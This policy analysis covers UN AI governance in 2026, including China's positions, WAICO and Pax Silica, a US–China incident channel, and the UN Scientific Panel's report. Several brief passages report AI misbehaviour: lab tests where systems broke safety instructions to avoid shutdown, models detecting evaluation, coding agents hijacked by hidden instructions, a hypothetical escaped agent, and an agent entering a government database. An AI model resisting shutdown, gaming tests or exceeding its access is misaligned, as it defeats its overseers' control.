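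This has not persuaded everyone. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network, but the head of the country's technology commission told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" in AI. He is developing a system that lets local start-ups use American or Chinese models. Cameroon is piloting a model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

China's opposition to American export controls explains more of its support for the UN. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and Chinese officials raise these restrictions at almost every UN meeting on AI. *China's envoy* (Zhang, 2024) reports that Fu was already objecting to "discriminatory barriers" in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. Ma's remarks about barriers, Fu's about "small circles" and Xi's warning in July 2026 against "overstretching the national security concept"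 are versions of the same complaint.

The UN is useful to China in opposing US chip export controls, even though a General Assembly resolution cannot lift them. The US Commerce Department tightened the controls again in November 2026, in the same week that Trump met Xi, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The controls also depend on other countries. For example, the most advanced chipmaking machines come from a Dutch company, ASML. If UN texts make such restrictions look illegitimate, more governments may hesitate to join them.

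China may also want the votes of developing countries, which could outvote everyone else in the Assembly if they voted together. Its emphasis on capacity-building matches what the Group of 77 and China wants. But the vote on the Panel is poor evidence that China can secure a majority, because the Panel also had European support. China's absence from the donors to the UN's small digital fund is another reason for doubt. It seems to prefer helping developing countries directly, through open models and training programmes that bring it more of the credit.

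There is some evidence that Chinese leaders are also worried about AI itself. According to Xinhua, Fu's speech to the Security Council covered both AI's inherent risks and the risks that follow from it, and urged states to avoid strategic miscalculation over its military uses. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed such fears.

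Such statements are easy to make, but China has also changed what it wants from talks with the United States. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. By July 2026, China was asking for technical rather than political talks, according to Quartz (2026). This change suggests that China wants more than the prestige of a meeting.

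Export controls and its standing among developing countries explain China's preference for the UN better than concern about risk does. China asked the Panel to focus on capacity-building, and took its concerns about AI incidents directly to the United States.

### WAICO and Pax Silica

China has also built an organisation outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner nations, mainly from the Global South, which matches if China was the 29th signatory. The United States did not join, and neither did most developing countries. Even if every signatory belonged to the Group of 77 and China, more than 100 of the bloc's members did not sign.

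Chinese officials describe WAICO's aims more clearly than its members' duties. They call it a platform for cooperation on innovation, and Xi pledged that it would help align global rules and technical standards. Neither description specifies what members must pay or whether they must adopt standards that the other members have agreed on.

Fu presented WAICO and the UN as compatible, praising both in the same speech and inviting more countries to join WAICO. If WAICO mainly trains officials and shares models, it could supply some of the capacity-building that the UN has not managed to finance. Its work on aligning standards, however, would overlap with that of UN bodies such as the ITU, which have a much wider membership. Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build an "alternative institutional structure". The Shanghai-based group's 29 member countries could also agree on wording among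 themselves and promote it together in the 2027 UN negotiations, so that WAICO would work through the UN but with China in a stronger position. So far, its members have had little time to do any of this.

The American alternative consists of partnerships and exports. The State Department launched Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, in December 2025.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country | China | United States |
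| Form | International organisation based in Shanghai | Non-binding declaration, coordinated by the State Department |
| Signatories by August 2026 | 29 | 24 |
| Main stated aims | Cooperation on innovation, aligned rules and standards | Secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths |
| Membership | Open to all countries, according to China | Countries the United States regards as trusted partners |

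The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and several Latin American countries joined Pax Silica at a summit in June 2026. There, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department then offered funding for three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a pilot to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. Helberg told the summit that countries did not need to control every layer of the technology themselves and should aim for "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

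The United States also promotes exports of complete American AI systems. Trump's July 2025 executive order on these exports was meant to get other countries to adopt American standards and governance models along with the technology. The administration is therefore not against global norms for AI, but it wants them to spread through products that countries choose to buy, while China wants governments to negotiate them in forums where many members support it.

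Both offers could leave other countries dependent on a superpower. The State Department told Capelouto that China's promises of partnership lead to dependency on Chinese infrastructure and poor technical standards. But in June 2026, the United States abruptly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, causing major disruption for foreign companies and governments that used them. A small country might reasonably want the UN to discuss such decisions, since it has little influence over either superpower on its own.

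### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed on a new arrangement in Washington that September. According to the White House fact sheet, they would create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The fact sheet calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's Foreign Ministry also announced a communication mechanism for AI incidents, in a one-page statement with few details (Associated Press, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

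Neither government said what counts as an incident or what it would tell the other. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, American officials could explain that they had not ordered the attack, but only if they knew about it and were willing to admit it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up.

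The next meeting took place in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The UN could not easily have produced this agreement, because Resolution 79/325 excludes military AI.

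The arrangement weakens the claim that only the UN can handle AI incidents. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, can warn each other faster without involving 191 other governments, and China evidently accepts this. When it calls the UN the "main channel", it still allows for others. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and still supported a global treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons five years later.

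A bilateral channel helps other countries much less. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister revealed on the day of the September Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The published arrangement would not require the United States or China to warn Australia about such an incident. Pax Silica and WAICO could each set up a warning system for their own members, but many countries belong to neither.

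## What have the Panel and the Dialogue achieved, and can they matter without US support?

Countries outside the American and Chinese arrangements can still turn to the Panel and the Dialogue, but the two had produced little by early December 2026. The Panel had published a preliminary report and its first thematic briefs, and the Dialogue had met once, for two days. Neither seems to have changed what any government requires of AI companies, but both are new, and a fairer test is whether governments can use the Panel's evidence and whether the Dialogue has brought them closer to agreeing on anything.

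### The preliminary report

The Panel released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. Ressa told journalists at the launch that the Panel's members wrote it in about a month and a half (United Nations transcript). The first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

The preliminary report covers seven domains. The table gives one finding from each.

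| Domain | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | The length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | In a Turkish trial, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice but underperformed in a later test without it |
| Economics | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect |
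| Security, systems and environment | Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked widely used AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims by AI models persuaded people as well as true ones did |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Machine translation of a sentence in Tigrinya turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" |
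| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

AI's capabilities were still improving quickly in early 2026, perhaps at an increasing pace. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Ressa said at the launch that the Panel's numbers, which ran through May, already felt old.

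Safeguards have not kept up. The Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also increasingly able to tell when they are being tested, so a good result may not show how they will behave in use. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share.

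This leaves governments with what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to regulate well, but by the time they have it, they may be too late. The Panel also says nobody knows yet whether time saved on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive, or how much AI increases the danger of biological attacks by non-state groups.

The Panel declined to recommend policies. At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. Ressa thought staying out of policy made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

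But the Panel did take some positions on policy. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that banning children from all generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and health. It also assumed that the UN is "the foremost global forum" on cross-border risks of this scale, and suggested a UN platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The United States and China disagree over this role for the UN, so an American official who wanted to dismiss the report could cite these passages.

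### The dispute over the Panel's independence

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown how it secures its independence from industry or governments. Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the group is not hostile to the project.

Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's reports, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. This worry seems less serious, because Resolution 79/325 gives governments no right to approve the text, and the Panel states that it "exercised full discretion" over the content. Their concern about the secretariat is better founded, because the secretariat is part of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate.

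The criticism about industry is harder to answer. The Panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector, but gives no amounts or conditions. It also had not published its members' declarations of interest, although Oweke had counted four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. But outsiders can't check for it. An employee of an AI company could have drafted a passage on how well that company's safeguards work without readers knowing. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the Panel could do the same at little cost.

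Tucker and colleagues also complain that the Panel smoothed over disagreements that it has a mandate to record. Ressa's remarks at the launch help explain how this happened. She said that people from 40 different contexts "build toward the center", and called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Seeking consensus in this way makes the alarming findings more credible, because they survived objections from experts from the United States, China and Russia, among others. It also hides which findings members disputed. The Panel describes disagreements in the research literature, for example about jobs and economic growth, but none between its own members.

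Another complaint is that the Panel focuses too much on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks, and too little on harms from existing systems. This seems overstated, since four of the seven domains deal mainly with how people already use AI. A better objection is that the Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves, but relies heavily on developers and organisations close to them for its evidence about capabilities. It could hardly avoid this, as few others can test the leading models, but it could have rated its confidence in each finding.

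The hasty drafting also left an inconsistency in the report. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, without naming a country. Later, the report gives the figure as roughly 60% of employment in the United States and uses 1940 as the baseline.

The Panel does not appear to have replied to Tucker and colleagues directly. Some critics would rather the Panel did not exist. The Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* calls it redundant, arguing that UNESCO and the ITU already cover the same ground. Both agencies work on AI, but neither has a standing mandate to assess the science regularly. The Panel overlaps more with the International AI Safety Report, a separate scientific assessment that Bengio also chairs.

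### The Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United States took part at working level. The plenaries covered four themes: AI's opportunities and implications; the AI divide; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight.

According to IISD, Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that he also proposed a pledge on child safety and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He again called for controls on autonomous weapons, although military AI is outside the Dialogue's remit. For the European Union, Roberto Viola of the European Commission stressed that a credible, independent scientific baseline was needed and warned against a race to the bottom.

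The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, arguing that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". They found broad convergence in some areas, and child protection stood out among the recurring themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

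Child protection is one of the easier subjects to agree on, because hardly any government would defend the harms involved. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the co-chairs recorded continuing differences among governments over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Most of the dispute between the United States and China therefore remains unresolved. The co-chairs wrote the summary on their own authority, so no state has formally accepted even the points on which views converged.

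The meeting may still have widened what governments discuss at the UN. Tanner and colleagues write that some participants in a private discussion two weeks later thought the Panel's report had extended the UN's view of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Governments had ranked capacity-building first before the meeting, so this would be a real change if it lasts.

### The November vote on a Russian resolution

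In late November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance. All member states sit on the committee, which considers texts on economics and development before the full Assembly does. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) gives 42 abstentions.

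The 13-point draft would have the Assembly endorse the UN as a convener of talks on AI and development, leaving military uses aside, according to EconoTimes. The Assembly would also support the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, and call for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. According to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026), the sponsors emphasised that a few states or companies must not monopolise AI.

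Several governments explained their positions:

| Government | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | For | The draft creates no duplicate processes |
| Mexico | For | Support, provided that states respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries have no secured resources to take part meaningfully in the 2027 Dialogue |
| United States | Against | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches |
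| United Kingdom | Against | The text lacks consensus |
| European Union | Against | The draft departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital process too early |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |

Neither EconoTimes nor the Russian outlets report how China, India or Brazil voted. African states were divided, with Burkina Faso co-sponsoring the draft and Zambia abstaining. The Group of 77 and China was also divided. Only 79 states voted in favour, so at least 55 of the bloc's 134 members did not vote for the text, and one member, Paraguay, voted against it.

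The EU said it objected to the timing and to the departure from an earlier commitment. This makes its position less contradictory than it looks, given that it had backed the Panel in February and praised independent science in Geneva. The separate process is probably the 2027 review of the Compact. If so, the EU thought Russia was trying to settle part of that negotiation before it had begun. Some governments may also have been unwilling to support any text on AI from Russia, Belarus and North Korea.

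The American vote is weak evidence of the US position on AI in particular. The United States also opposed a resolution on trade, which passed by 134 votes to three, and one on sand and dust storms, which it opposed because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran. It voted against several other development texts that week, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026).

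The 79 votes in favour and 57 against can't be read as a count of states that back China's idea of UN-centred governance and states that oppose the UN. It is more informative to compare the vote with February's, when only two states opposed the Panel's appointment. This time, 57 opposed a text that supported the same Panel but also made a claim about the UN's role. Russia won the vote, but without the consensus that had carried Resolution 79/325. Kommersant reported that the full Assembly would take up the draft in December, and the Assembly does not appear to have acted on it by 5 December.

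### Can the UN matter without the United States?

Sceptics can cite the Panel's own findings that most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and that private firms decide when a model is safe enough to release. If the Dialogue agreed that outsiders should test every leading model before release, the American government could decline to require it, and American companies could carry on as before.

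American opposition also affects what other governments can agree on. To get the United States to join a consensus, they probably have to avoid anything resembling global rules. They can write a stronger text without it, but that text wouldn't apply in the country where companies build most of the leading models. The Center on International Cooperation sees a similar tension in any universal forum, because including every country makes the forum legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

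Funding is another difficulty. The Panel and the Dialogue must work within existing resources, and the United States owes the largest share of the UN's regular budget, 22%. At the launch of the Panel's report, Guterres complained that member states do not always pay in full or on time.

Defenders of the UN process reply that much of AI governance concerns how people use AI, which other governments control in their own countries. In the case of the Tigrinya translations, for example, Ethiopia's health ministry could refuse to buy a translation tool until the seller had tested it on medical sentences in the languages its patients speak. The ministry would not need American consent, and a small ministry could learn about the problem from the Panel without employing its own AI researchers.

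Governments also have some leverage over American companies, which want to sell abroad. For example, the European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents. If many other countries adopted the same reporting form after discussing it at the Dialogue, companies would have a commercial reason to use it. Small countries have a reason to coordinate because each has much less leverage alone than the EU. However, the United States might retaliate, and the EU could spread its rules without the UN's help.

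Companies have been more willing than the Trump administration to take part in UN activities, as the launch of the Dialogue showed in 2025. In July 2026, the heads of Nvidia and Amazon joined a new ITU commission alongside the leaders of countries such as Rwanda and Estonia, according to Tanner and colleagues. But the commission's priority is to help the 2.2 billion people still offline. A company can support that goal without accepting any limit on its models, and may gain customers.

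The claim that the UN can coordinate other forums is weaker so far. Coordination is needed because the G7, the OECD, the AI summits and the standards bodies all work on AI with different members. The Panel describes these venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". But a two-day annual meeting can't coordinate much, and the November vote showed that governments disagree about the UN's role even when they support its institutions.

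Shared evidence may have more effect. Participants in the July discussion saw the forums converging on the same risks, partly because of the Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report. Some of that agreement may simply be because Bengio chairs both the Panel and the safety report.

UN norms can influence the United States even without its formal agreement. The United States never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it accepts most of the convention's rules as customary law. However, American diplomats spent years negotiating that convention, and the US Navy benefits when other countries respect the rules on navigation. The Trump administration sees no comparable benefit in global rules for AI. Without American support, the UN process could plausibly help other countries buy, test and regulate AI, but it is unlikely to control how American companies develop the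 most advanced models.

### The 2027 calendar

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. In October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs, according to the Center on International Cooperation. They have a harder task than their predecessors because they must seek the common understandings due before the Compact's review in September 2027.

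Governments could probably agree on a short text about protecting children or testing AI in more languages, and even the United States might accept it. A text that describes the UN as the main forum would probably reopen the November dispute. The co-chairs also have to address Zambia's complaint, because it would be harder to present the common understandings as shared by all countries if poorer ones could not afford to help negotiate them.

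A new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027 and will inherit a global fund for AI that has no money. Guterres championed the fund, the Panel and the Dialogue, and his successor may care less about them. The United States and China can each veto candidates for the post, so an open advocate of either side's position on AI would have struggled to get it.

The General Assembly has so far not authorised a Dialogue after May 2027, but the Panel's members serve until February 2029. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, the members could spend the last 21 months of their terms without the meeting at which the Panel is supposed to present its findings.
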